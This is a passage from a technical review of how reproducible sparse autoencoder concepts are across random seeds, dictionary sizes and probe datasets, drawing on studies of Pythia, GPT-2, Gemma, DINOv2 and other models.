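| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | TopK SAE, 8,192 | nearest neighbour, decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
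| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | TopK SAE, 15 | one-to-one, cosine above 0.7 | 93% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | TopK SAE, 16,384 | one-to-one, average cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | TopK SAE, 65,536 | same | 0.79 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | TopK SAE, 2,000 | same | 0.54 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | semi-NMF, 2,000 | same | 0.93 |

The percentages and the average cosines are on different scales, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean more agreement. In the SAE runs where Lim and colleagues found that 64% of the concepts were stable, the mean best-match cosine was 0.79. The averages of about 0.8 that Song and colleagues found could therefore describe roughly the same amount of agreement as a share of 64%.

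An average cosine is also hard to interpret without the width of the layer, because the cosine expected by chance is higher in narrow layers. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 between SAEs trained on networks that solve differential equations. That would be well above chance in a layer with several hundred dimensions, but unrelated dictionaries could reach it in a layer with a few dozen.

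What the seed controls can also vary between experiments. Lim and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, fed the data to every run in the same order, so the seed set only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues think the fixed order makes their runs easier to match, but they have not tested what happens when the order changes too. Sharing the starting weights also makes SAEs easier to match. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this is why other researchers could match concepts so well between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

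### What the tests agree on

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, and their most consistent finding is that runs become more similar as training goes on. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found this. For one type of SAE, agreement between runs was still rising when Song and colleagues stopped training. Some of the reported instability therefore comes from unfinished training. Unfinished training can't explain all of it, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues and still found only 42% of the concepts in both runs.

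Allowing more active concepts per token usually lowers agreement between TopK SAEs. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of concepts were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, 69% of the concepts were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend.

A smaller $k$ does not always give better agreement. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640, and agreement was best at 20 on Pythia 160M but at 80 on Gemma 2 2B. They also varied $k$ on synthetic data in which eight of 40 known concepts were active at a time, and recovery of the known vectors peaked at $k=8$. That test is weaker evidence than it seems because the activations had only eight dimensions. Any eight linearly independent vectors can rebuild every point in eight dimensions exactly, so the sparsity limit did little to single out the true dictionary.

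Larger dictionaries tend to agree less across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this when they changed only the dictionary size, and the 15-concept result fits the trend. But a moderate increase in size doesn't necessarily reduce agreement. Lim and colleagues found that 67% of concepts were stable with a dictionary of 12,288 concepts on Pythia 160M, slightly more than with 8,192 on the smaller Pythia 70M.

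A dictionary can also be too small to be stable, at least when all concepts are equally common. Song and colleagues made synthetic activations in 20 dimensions from 800 known vectors and trained SAEs with room for only 80. The average matched cosine between runs was 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for two random sets of 80 vectors. Each run had to leave out most of the concepts, and nothing favoured one selection over another. In real activations, some patterns are much more common than others. When Song and colleagues made some groups of concepts more frequent, those groups took up a disproportionate share of the dictionary. This may be why a dictionary of 15 concepts can be so stable, since it has room only for the most prominent patterns and every run finds most of them.

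Agreement between seeds also varies by layer, but not in the same way in every model. Paulo and Belrose found similar overlap throughout the middle layers of Pythia 160M and less in the early layers and the last layer. Li found that in DINOv2, the share of matched concepts with nearly the same effect on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### The dispute over TopK

The studies disagree on which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for standard SAEs than for TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. Standard SAEs were also more stable on DINOv2, with 0.71 against 0.54 for TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable, with 0.82 against 0.47 for standard SAEs on Pythia 160M and 0.79 against 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B. Their ranking also differed between models, with JumpReLU SAEs second to last on Pythia 160M but second on Gemma 2 2B.

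The results probably conflict partly because Song and colleagues tested each type of SAE at the sparsity where it was most stable, while Paulo and Belrose tested all types at the same sparsity. The standard SAEs on Pythia 160M also had many concepts that were hardly ever active, which lowered their average stability.

Song and colleagues have a theoretical reason to favour TopK. Suppose an SAE rebuilds every training input exactly, and its encoder produces every possible code with $k$ active concepts. If two different codes gave the same activations, the encoder would have to return both codes for one input, but it can return only one. The dictionary therefore meets the spark condition, so Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem applies to it. But there are infinitely many possible codes, so no finite training set can cover them all. Real SAEs also don't rebuild their inputs exactly. The TopK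 SAE on DINOv2 missed about 10% of the variation.

They tested the argument on synthetic data with 16 known vectors in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. The TopK SAE matched the known vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, and the standard SAE with 0.63. Two random sets of 16 vectors in eight dimensions, paired in the best possible way, would average roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE had recovered almost nothing. For each type of SAE, agreement between five seeds rose along with recovery of the known vectors and ended at a similar level.

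Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAE an advantage by setting its dictionary size and $k$ to the true values, which no analyst knows for a real network. In the earlier test with a dictionary twice the true size, agreement between runs was much lower.

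## What differs between runs: noise, missed concepts or another basis for the same subspace

A concept from one run may have no match in the next for at least three reasons. It may be noise, a direction that came from the run's random starting weights and describes nothing in the activations. It may be a real pattern that the other run missed because its dictionary was too small to include it. Or both runs may describe the same subspace of the activations with different axes.

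If a concept found in only one run is noise, removing it should make almost no difference, and other runs should contain nothing related to it. If it is a real concept that the other run missed, that run should reconstruct inputs containing the concept less well, and a larger dictionary should find it. If the runs only use different bases for the same subspace, both should reconstruct those inputs equally well, and a group of concepts in one run should span the same directions as a group in the other.

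### The same subspace with different axes

A group of concept vectors spans a subspace, which consists of everything that combinations of the vectors can produce. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two such subspaces with a score they call subspace stability, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the ones already used, and so on. If the columns of $B$ and $B'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two $r$-dimensional subspaces, the score is

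$$S=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{1}{r}\,\|B^\top B'\|_F^2.$$

Suppose run 1 returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and run 2 returns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Both pairs span the same plane, so $S=1$, even though each vector has turned by 45 degrees. The matched vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.707, so both would still count as found again at the usual threshold.

In three dimensions, the number of matched concepts can drop to zero. For example, rotating three perpendicular axes can give (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest cosine between any new axis and any old one is then 0.67, but subspace stability is still 1. In four dimensions, the highest cosine can fall to 0.5.

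A high score means little for large groups of vectors, because large subspaces overlap even by chance. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $p$-dimensional layer score $r/p$ on average. A full dictionary of 16,384 vectors normally spans all 768 dimensions of its layer, and any two dictionaries that do so score 1. The score is informative only for groups that span far fewer dimensions than the layer has, and it then depends on how the analyst chose the groups.

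### Unstable concepts in GPT-2

The most detailed evidence on concepts that fail to repeat comes from 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. About 52% of the concepts were stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). The remaining 38% appeared in some runs but not others, as we would expect if they were real concepts that only some of the dictionaries included. But concepts whose best cosine similarities are close to 0.7 would produce the same pattern.

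To see how much stable and unstable concepts matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the codes of randomly chosen concepts from each group to zero and measured the damage. Because unstable concepts are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and reach lower codes, the researchers removed four unstable concepts in one test for every stable concept in the other. They measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAE still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when using the damaged reconstruction. Removing unstable concepts did little harm on either measure, while removing stable ones did much more. They repeated the test with each damaged reconstruction scaled back to its original length, in case the harm came only from shrinking the activations.

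Rarity alone does not explain the difference, because the ratio is four to one. The result fits the noise explanation but would also fit real concepts with small effects.

The result also may not hold for the few concepts that matter most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the 50 most important concepts in a dictionary recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole, by 7 to 53 percentage points, in models where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variation in activations. This was true for TopK SAEs and two related types. In the two Gemma models, the top 50 did not recur less often. The masking test drew concepts at random from thousands, so it would mostly have missed such a small group.

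Unstable concepts in GPT-2 also respond to different things than stable ones do. A language model described each concept, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted the words used in descriptions that predicted activity reasonably well. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable concepts and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable concepts responded to words containing "cran" or words starting with "Tor", and typical stable ones to reflexive pronouns or phrases such as "so as to". The difference is regular enough that GPT-5, given only 100 labelled descriptions as examples, sorted 100 new ones into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

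A concept that detects words containing "cran" is responding to a real pattern in English text. English has far more such fragments than a concept dictionary can hold, so each run may end up with a different selection. But good descriptions cannot establish that GPT-2 uses these patterns, since they also turned up in the test on a model with random weights.

### Do the unstable concepts share a subspace?

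Gerasimov and colleagues favour the explanation that only the axes differ. They began by measuring how many dimensions each group of vectors fills, using the effective rank. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix that holds the vectors, and $p_k$ is $\sigma_k$ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

The effective dimension of a set of vectors equals $r$ when they spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, and 1 when they all lie along one line. For samples of equal size, it was 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions for unstable concepts and 80–81% for stable ones.

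They then found that the $r$ strongest directions among one run's unstable vectors capture about as much of the squared length of another run's unstable vectors as that other run's own $r$ strongest directions do. A classifier trained to recognise unstable concepts from their vectors in one run also worked almost as well on another run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged concepts that are unstable with the share of unstable concepts that are flagged, was about 0.7. Flagging every concept as unstable would score around 0.2.

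The unstable concepts of different runs therefore come from the same region of activation space, but that region is large. An effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of any vector's squared length on average, so the agreement is impressive only where a few directions are enough to capture the concepts.

Even if runs share a region, they may have found different concepts in it. Suppose the region holds thousands of word fragments and each run finds a different few hundred. The strongest directions would still agree between runs because they depend on the region as a whole, but each run would have missed most of the concepts. Even random vectors would agree in this way if every run drew them from the same uneven distribution.

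Comparing what the groups contribute to each input would be a sharper test. If only the axes differ, the unstable groups $G$ and $G'$ of two runs should satisfy

$$\sum_{j\in G}u_jv_j^\top\approx\sum_{j\in G'}u'_jv_j'^\top,$$

with $u_j$ again the codes of concept $j$ and $v_j$ its vector. If one run missed a concept, the two sides should differ on the inputs that contain it. Gerasimov and colleagues themselves present their results as evidence for one possible mechanism and do not claim that it produces every unstable concept.

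They also built synthetic data to check that the mechanism can work. Of 100 known vectors in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these vectors. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but the concepts matched to the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Across runs, these unstable concepts spanned subspaces that were more similar than expected by chance.

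If runs differed only in their choice of axes within a plane, the reappearance rate should have been higher than a quarter. When a run has four vectors in the plane, pointing in opposite pairs at right angles, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which the threshold counts as a match. The lower rate suggests that many learned vectors pointed partly out of the plane, or that some runs had too few vectors there to cover it. Gerasimov and colleagues still partly recovered the 20 true vectors. They took inputs on which just one unstable concept was active, added the SAE's remaining error to that concept's vector and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true vectors than the SAE's own concepts were, but the method required knowing how many true vectors there were.

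### Crowded concepts repeat more often

Lim and colleagues looked for signs of instability that are visible in a single run. They calculated six statistics for each concept in their SAEs on Pythia 70M, then trained a simple classifier on these statistics to separate the concepts that both other runs contained from those that neither contained. They measured its success by the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable concept above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

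| Statistic used alone | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest vectors in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the concept is removed | 0.802 |
| Average code when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| How often the concept is active | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias, which shifts the level at which the concept responds | 0.545 |
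| All six together | 0.869 |

The classifier worked almost as well on another seed's dictionary. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2. In practice it would do somewhat worse, because these tests leave out the hardest cases, which are concepts that only one of the two other runs contained. They also leave out concepts active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

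Crowded concepts were more stable across runs than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation.

The link between crowding and stability could have been an artefact, because both depend on cosines between concept vectors. In a crowded region, a concept might pass the threshold by matching a nearby vector rather than its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing codes on the same tokens. The codes of a stable concept and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, rising to 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of concepts. With the second-best match, or with the concept's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, the median was at most 0.03. They also rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence,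 and found that crowding no longer predicted stability.

Lim and colleagues take the overlap in codes as evidence against the subspace account, because matches that were arbitrary vectors from a shared subspace would not be active on the same tokens. That argument holds for stable concepts, the only ones they checked. Gerasimov and colleagues use a shared subspace to explain the unstable concepts, so the two sets of results are compatible.

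The low correlation between neighbours may also explain why crowding gives so little freedom to mix concepts. Replacing two concepts with mixtures of them makes little difference on inputs that contain both. But an input that contains only one of them then needs two active mixtures instead of one active concept, and a TopK SAE allows only $k$ to be active. Two concepts with nearby vectors can therefore still be hard to mix if they are active on different tokens.

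Unstable vectors fill fewer dimensions in GPT-2 but are less crowded in Pythia. These findings are compatible because 450 dimensions leave plenty of room. A random vector's closest neighbour among the roughly 1,600 unstable concepts of one GPT-2 dictionary would have a cosine of only about 0.18 with it.

### Days of the week and other curved concepts

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B hundreds of short sentences that mention a time and a day of the week. The activations formed a circle, with similar days close together. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the Wednesday group to the centre of the Thursday group changed the model's predictions smoothly too, so the shape matters for the model's behaviour. Such curved shapes are called manifolds. Temperatures and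 ages lie along lines, and years along a helix.

An SAE can represent a circle with a few vectors that span its plane and are all active for every point, while their codes vary from point to point. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE can also use vectors that each respond to one stretch of the circle, which they call tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 concepts on points from a circle. The SAEs tiled the circle, with shorter arcs when they had more concepts.

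If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating a tiling by any angle leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose one run finds eight concepts, each covering a 45-degree arc, centred at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and another run centres its eight at 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and so on. Each concept in the second run then covers half the inputs of one concept from the first run and half those of the next. Days of the week form seven clumps, which should favour tilings centred on the clumps, but a year or a colour has no such natural divisions.

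This instability barely shows up in cosine similarity, though. The closest vectors in the two runs are 22.5 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.92, so the usual count would match all eight concepts, even though their names might have changed. Different tilings can explain unmatched concepts only if the tiles are coarse or the manifold fills more dimensions. For instance, three concepts on a circle can end up 60 degrees from their nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5.

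Tiling may also be less common than you would expect from the circle example. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving after about two vectors per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The ambiguity remains even without tiling, because when points are spread evenly in all directions, any set of perpendicular axes is as good as any other.

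In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs spread each manifold over many more concepts than it has dimensions, and that these concepts overlapped, so the result was neither clean capture nor clean tiling. On the manifold for calendar years, some concepts responded to the last digit, recurring every ten years, and others to the decade. A second run can divide such a manifold differently without losing any of it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares four SAE runs on a physics model and finds a similar spread. One run had no isolated concept for a property labelled "auxiliary", but in every run more than 100 concepts rose or fell steadily with it.

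Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different types and settings. The SAEs' concept vectors agreed only weakly, and so did their codes on random text. On inputs from a single manifold, such as the days of the week, the codes agreed strongly. This supports the idea that runs capture the same shape but divide it into concepts differently. However, part of the agreement is guaranteed, because any SAE that rebuilds the activations well must preserve their shape.

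### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Noise from the starting weights should fade as training continues. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable concepts fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. They also started an SAE from concepts pooled from many runs and trained it briefly. Some concepts drifted towards less reproducible directions, presumably because these improved the reconstruction. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain most unstable concepts, although these tests can't rule it out for any individual concept.

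Runs may miss concepts because a dictionary has limited space. In a simple model by Michaud and colleagues, in which each real concept needs one place, the best dictionary of size $N$ contains the $N$ most frequent concepts, so every run that finds it misses the same rare ones. Limited space makes runs differ only if several concepts near the cutoff are almost equally frequent, or if training doesn't reach the best dictionary. Word fragments could well differ between runs for the first reason, because they are numerous and individually rare.

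Experiments with larger dictionaries have not established why runs differ. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the dictionary four times larger, the share of unstable concepts fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The number of unstable concepts in GPT-2 still grew, from about 3,600 to 5,800, perhaps because the added entries captured even rarer patterns. Looking for each missing concept in the larger dictionary would be more informative than comparing shares.

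Five concepts from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, are good candidates for missed concepts. Four respond to amino acids that hold zinc ions in place, and one responds to a particular site in enzymes. Protein databases and sequence patterns confirm these descriptions, but runs with other seeds had no close match for any of the five. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the other runs covered the same subspace with different axes. In each run, they took up to eight concepts whose activity correlated most with the target concept, then compared the subspaces these groups spanned. The average subspace stability was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for concepts that detect a single amino acid and about 0.02 for random subspaces.

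That is evidence against a shared subspace, but the grouping could have hidden one. Jedryszek and Crook included only concepts with a correlation of at least 0.15, positive or negative. Two tiles of the same manifold are never active together, and if each is active on 0.5% of inputs, their correlation is about −0.005, so the test would have left them out. They also did not vary the size of the groups, and five concepts are a small sample.

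The strongest evidence that runs often produce different axes for the same activations comes from changing the training objective. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment with Gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder determines which concepts are active and another sets the size of their codes. The usual sparsity penalty applies only to the first part. On GPT-2, only 11% of the 50 most important concepts recurred under another seed. With an added penalty on the codes themselves, 98% did, and the share of variation left unexplained fell slightly, from 15.7% to 14.6%. A weaker penalty, applied only to the parameters that set the size of the codes, still raised recurrence to 89%.

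A penalty on the codes can favour one set of axes over another that fits equally well. An input at (1, 0) needs a single code of 1 if one concept vector points along it. If the two vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), it needs two codes of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Both pairs rebuild the input perfectly, as in the earlier five-image example, but the penalty favours the first. Such a penalty would probably not have made nearly all of the 50 concepts recur if they had been noise or if the dictionary had been too small for them.

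The results of Gerasimov and colleagues also support this. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80, which leaves more freedom to mix, increased the share of unstable concepts in TopK SAEs from 5.3% to 11.8%. In standard SAEs, which penalise the codes, only 0.3% of concepts were unstable, against 9.8% in a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity. The standard SAEs also explained less of the variation, 83% against 89%, so they may have avoided some unstable concepts by leaving out the part of the activations that is hardest to pin down. The Gated SAEs lost no accuracy, so that objection does not apply to them. But the Gated SAE result covers only the most important concepts. The rare word fragments that make up much of the unstable group in GPT-2 may still be concepts that some runs find and others miss.

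## How the probe data change the concepts

Every run in the random-seed experiments used the same activations. New probe data change the activation matrix, so they can change the result of any method, even PCA, which has only one solution for a given matrix.

Two analysts who study how the same image classifier recognises police vans can extract different concepts if they use different collections of photographs. The samples may differ by chance, a concept may be more common in one collection, different concepts may occur together in each collection, or the photographs may be of a kind that was not in the network's training data.

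Chance matters most when samples are small. If 2% of all police-van photographs show the van at night, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. If two analysts each draw such a sample, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them gets any night photographs. For a sample of 500, the chance of containing none falls to about 1 in 24,000.

Adding photographs won't make the concepts the same if the collections show different things. A collection from northern Norway may show snow in half its photographs, and one from southern Spain in almost none. A dictionary with room for 25 concepts will probably include snow if it is learned from the first collection but not if it is learned from the second, however large both become.

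Two collections can also contain the same concepts equally often but combine them differently. Suppose vans and crowds are equally common in both, but nine in ten van photographs also show a crowd in one collection, and only two in ten in the other. K-means returns the average of each cluster. If it puts all the van photographs in one cluster, and the vectors for van and crowd have length 1 and are at right angles, its "van" concept is van + 0.9 crowd in the first collection and van + 0.2 crowd in the second. Their cosine similarity is

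$$\frac{1+0.9\cdot0.2}{\sqrt{1+0.9^2}\,\sqrt{1+0.2^2}}\approx0.86,$$

so they would count as the same concept. Yet the crowd contributes 45% of the first vector's squared length and 4% of the second's. A few photographs of a van alone can settle an exact factorisation, but k-means only averages them in.

A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs still computes activations for infrared images, though nothing in its training shaped its response to them. Extraction from those activations may return a concept for infrared glare that plays no part when the network classifies ordinary photographs.

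### Fresh samples of the same classes

Fel and colleagues (2023) repeated concept extraction on different subsets of 1,000 images, for ten ImageNet classes and three image classifiers. They used the last layer before classification and matched the concepts with the Hungarian algorithm. The average distance between matched concepts (apparently 1 minus the cosine, so lower means more similar) was 0.38–0.43 for PCA, 0.14–0.17 for NMF and 0.04–0.08 for k-means, depending on the network.

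The subsets may not have been fully independent. The paper reports 16,000 images per class, over ten times as many as ImageNet's training set has, so the images were probably crops. Two subsets could then contain crops of the same photograph, which would make every method look more stable than it would be on new photographs.

PCA came last, which is surprising for a method with a unique solution. This is possibly because many of its directions have nearly equal variances. Suppose the variances of the true concepts are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In 1,000 images, two uncorrelated concepts with variances $a$ and $b$ typically have a chance covariance of about $\sqrt{ab/1000}$. By the earlier formula for PCA, this turns the first two vectors by about 3 degrees, but the 20th and 21st by about 26. The dictionaries in this test had about 20 concepts, judging by the fact that 95% of the k-means codes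 were zero. Each vector also mixes with its other neighbours, and two samples turn the vectors independently, so an average cosine of 0.6 is plausible. If this is the cause, the first few PCA concepts should be stable and the later ones should not, but an average over all of them can't show this.

Sign flips could also explain the result. The sign of a PCA vector is arbitrary, and Fel and colleagues do not state whether their matching ignored it. If it did not, and PCA returned the same axes each time with random signs, about half the vectors would match at a distance of 0. The algorithm would pair each flipped vector with a different axis, at right angles to it and so at a distance of 1. The average would be about 0.5, which is higher than the measured 0.4, so sign flips alone could account for the figure. Flips may have been rarer in practice, because common PCA software chooses signs by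 a fixed rule, such as making the largest entry positive.

The comparison also favours k-means and NMF. Fel and colleagues note that networks cluster images of the same class together in the last layer, so all the cluster centres for one class share a large common part. If this part makes up 80% of each centre's squared length, two otherwise unrelated centres have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. The measured distance of 0.06 would then mean that the parts that distinguish the centres have a cosine of about 0.7. PCA normally subtracts the average activation first, which removes this common part from its vectors. Repeating the test with absolute cosines, and with the average subtracted for every method, would show how much of PCA's disadvantage is real.

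Sampling error also affects concept vectors that come from labelled examples. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier to recognise a concept such as "stripes" from a network's activations, and used the classifier's weights as the concept vector. They did this 15 times per concept on six image networks. Their stability score multiplies the average cosine between runs by the classifier's F1 score, so a concept scores high only if its vectors are similar across runs and recognise it well. Stability rose with the number of example images, but in most cases 80 images were only slightly better than 40 or 60, so they recommend at least 40 to 60. ACE starts with 50 images of a class, but these aren't labelled by concept, so it presumably needs more.

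Stability also depended on the size of the vector. In an early layer of the object detector YOLOv5, vectors that covered every position on the activation grid had an average cosine of only 0.35 between runs. The cosine rose to 0.98 when Mikriukov and colleagues first averaged the activations over all positions, which left far fewer numbers to estimate from the same images. Averaging over the channels instead, which keeps only the positions, produced vectors that were stable but not useful. In the deepest ResNet50 layer tested, these vectors had a cosine of 0.98 between runs but an F1 score of only 0.42.

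For the object detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues used ICE to find image patches of heads, legs and torsos, selected the concepts by eye, and pasted the patches onto random noise. They did this only once, so the 15 runs don't test whether ICE would find the same concepts again. The noise backgrounds also make these images unlike the detectors' training images.

### More data and selected data

An SAE needs much less data to reconstruct activations well than to give repeatable concepts. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from three language models and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They measured reconstruction by how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means the predictions get no worse, and 0 means they are no better than when the activations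 are replaced with zeros. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was within 0.007 of the reference with 5 million activations and within 0.002 with 50 million.

The concepts took much longer to settle. The table gives the percentage of concepts that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest codes across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active concepts than others.

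| Model | Type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | standard | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | standard | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 160M | standard | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

An analyst who stops collecting data when reconstruction stops improving will therefore stop too early to get repeatable concepts. No row has levelled off by 50 million, so the table doesn't show how much data would be enough.

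The additional data may not have caused the whole rise. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations would last about 2,400 steps, and 500 million about 244,000. If the small runs were that short, some of the improvement came from longer training. The runs probably also shared their starting weights, which would make the matches better than an analyst using a new seed should expect.

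How the data are selected also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which keeps adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. This gives unusual activations far more weight than they have in the original data. In the 5-million farthest-point sample from Gemma, the average activation was 29% longer than in the full data, while random sampling left the average length unchanged. SAEs trained on the farthest-point samples reconstructed activations less well, but automatic descriptions of their concepts were more accurate in 79% of comparisons. Choosing a sampling method by the quality of the descriptions would therefore often mean choosing the sample that represents the data less well. Farthest-point sampling also violates a condition of their convergence theorem, which requires both samples to represent the same distribution.

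### Common concepts return more reliably

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP2 represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 concepts on 600,000 such vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They call a concept's average code its energy. For SigLIP2, 512 concepts had about 99% of the total energy.

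Across five seeds, the average matched cosine was 0.16 for all the concepts but 0.92 for the 512 with the most energy. If both figures describe the same matches, the other 3,584 concepts averaged about 0.05, no better than unrelated directions. Many of these lower-energy concepts were hardly ever active, but others described rare things such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. High-energy concepts included "red" and "two women". However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that high energy didn't guarantee stability for the most important concepts in some language models.

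Papadimitriou and colleagues then trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five images per caption to five captions per image. Most concepts responded almost only to images or almost only to text, so shifting the mixture toward captions made image concepts about five times rarer without removing any from the data. The SAEs returned fewer image concepts when there were fewer images, but the high-energy concepts seemed to stay the same.

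The evidence for this second result is weaker than for the seeds. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared the mixtures on UMAP plots, which flatten the dictionary into two dimensions in a way meant to keep similar vectors close together. Two vectors 40 degrees apart could land in the same region of the plot. They calculated matched cosines for the seeds but give none for the mixtures. All seven mixtures came from COCO, so the test changed the balance between images and text but not what the images showed.

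A concept's energy depends on the probe data as well as the model. A yak concept has low energy on COCO but would have high energy on photographs of Tibetan farms. Papadimitriou and colleagues recommend relying on high-energy concepts and treating the rest with caution, but changing the photographs can change which concepts have high energy.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues prove a theorem, the recovery principle, about which concepts a limited dictionary will contain. As in their uniqueness theorem, they assume that activations come from a true dictionary of $M$ concepts with $K$ active per input. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain concept $i$, with the concepts numbered from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ cannot hold all of them if $m$ is smaller than $M$. The frequencies of the concepts beyond the $m$ most common add up to

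$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j.$$

According to the theorem, the dictionary contains a vector close to concept $i$, active on nearly the same inputs, whenever

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on $m$ or $M$. Common concepts therefore appear first, and the list grows as the dictionary gets larger.

Suppose the frequencies are proportional to $1/i^2$, so the second concept is a quarter as common as the first. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common concepts. Even with $C=1$, that is only 128 concepts for a dictionary of 16,384, and quadrupling the dictionary only doubles that number. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the concepts than the theorem guarantees.

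The proof shows that a dictionary with a low error overall must also have a low error on common combinations of concepts. For each such combination, some $K$ of the learned vectors must span nearly the same subspace as the true vectors for those concepts. Combinations that share only one concept then isolate that concept. For example, the planes for "tree and sidewalk" and "tree and bench" meet only along "tree".

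The theorem requires that concepts be frequent, that the reconstruction error be within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that the dictionary use the right number of concepts per input. It also requires that whenever one concept is present, any other concept has at least some fixed probability of being absent. If vans always appear with crowds, this probability is zero and the guarantee fails, however common vans are.

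When related concepts are hard to separate, an SAE may merge them into one. In one of their smaller SAEs, with a dictionary of 4,096, a single concept responded both to the word "transform" and to a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. A dictionary of 131,072 had separate concepts for the word, the films and electrical transformers.

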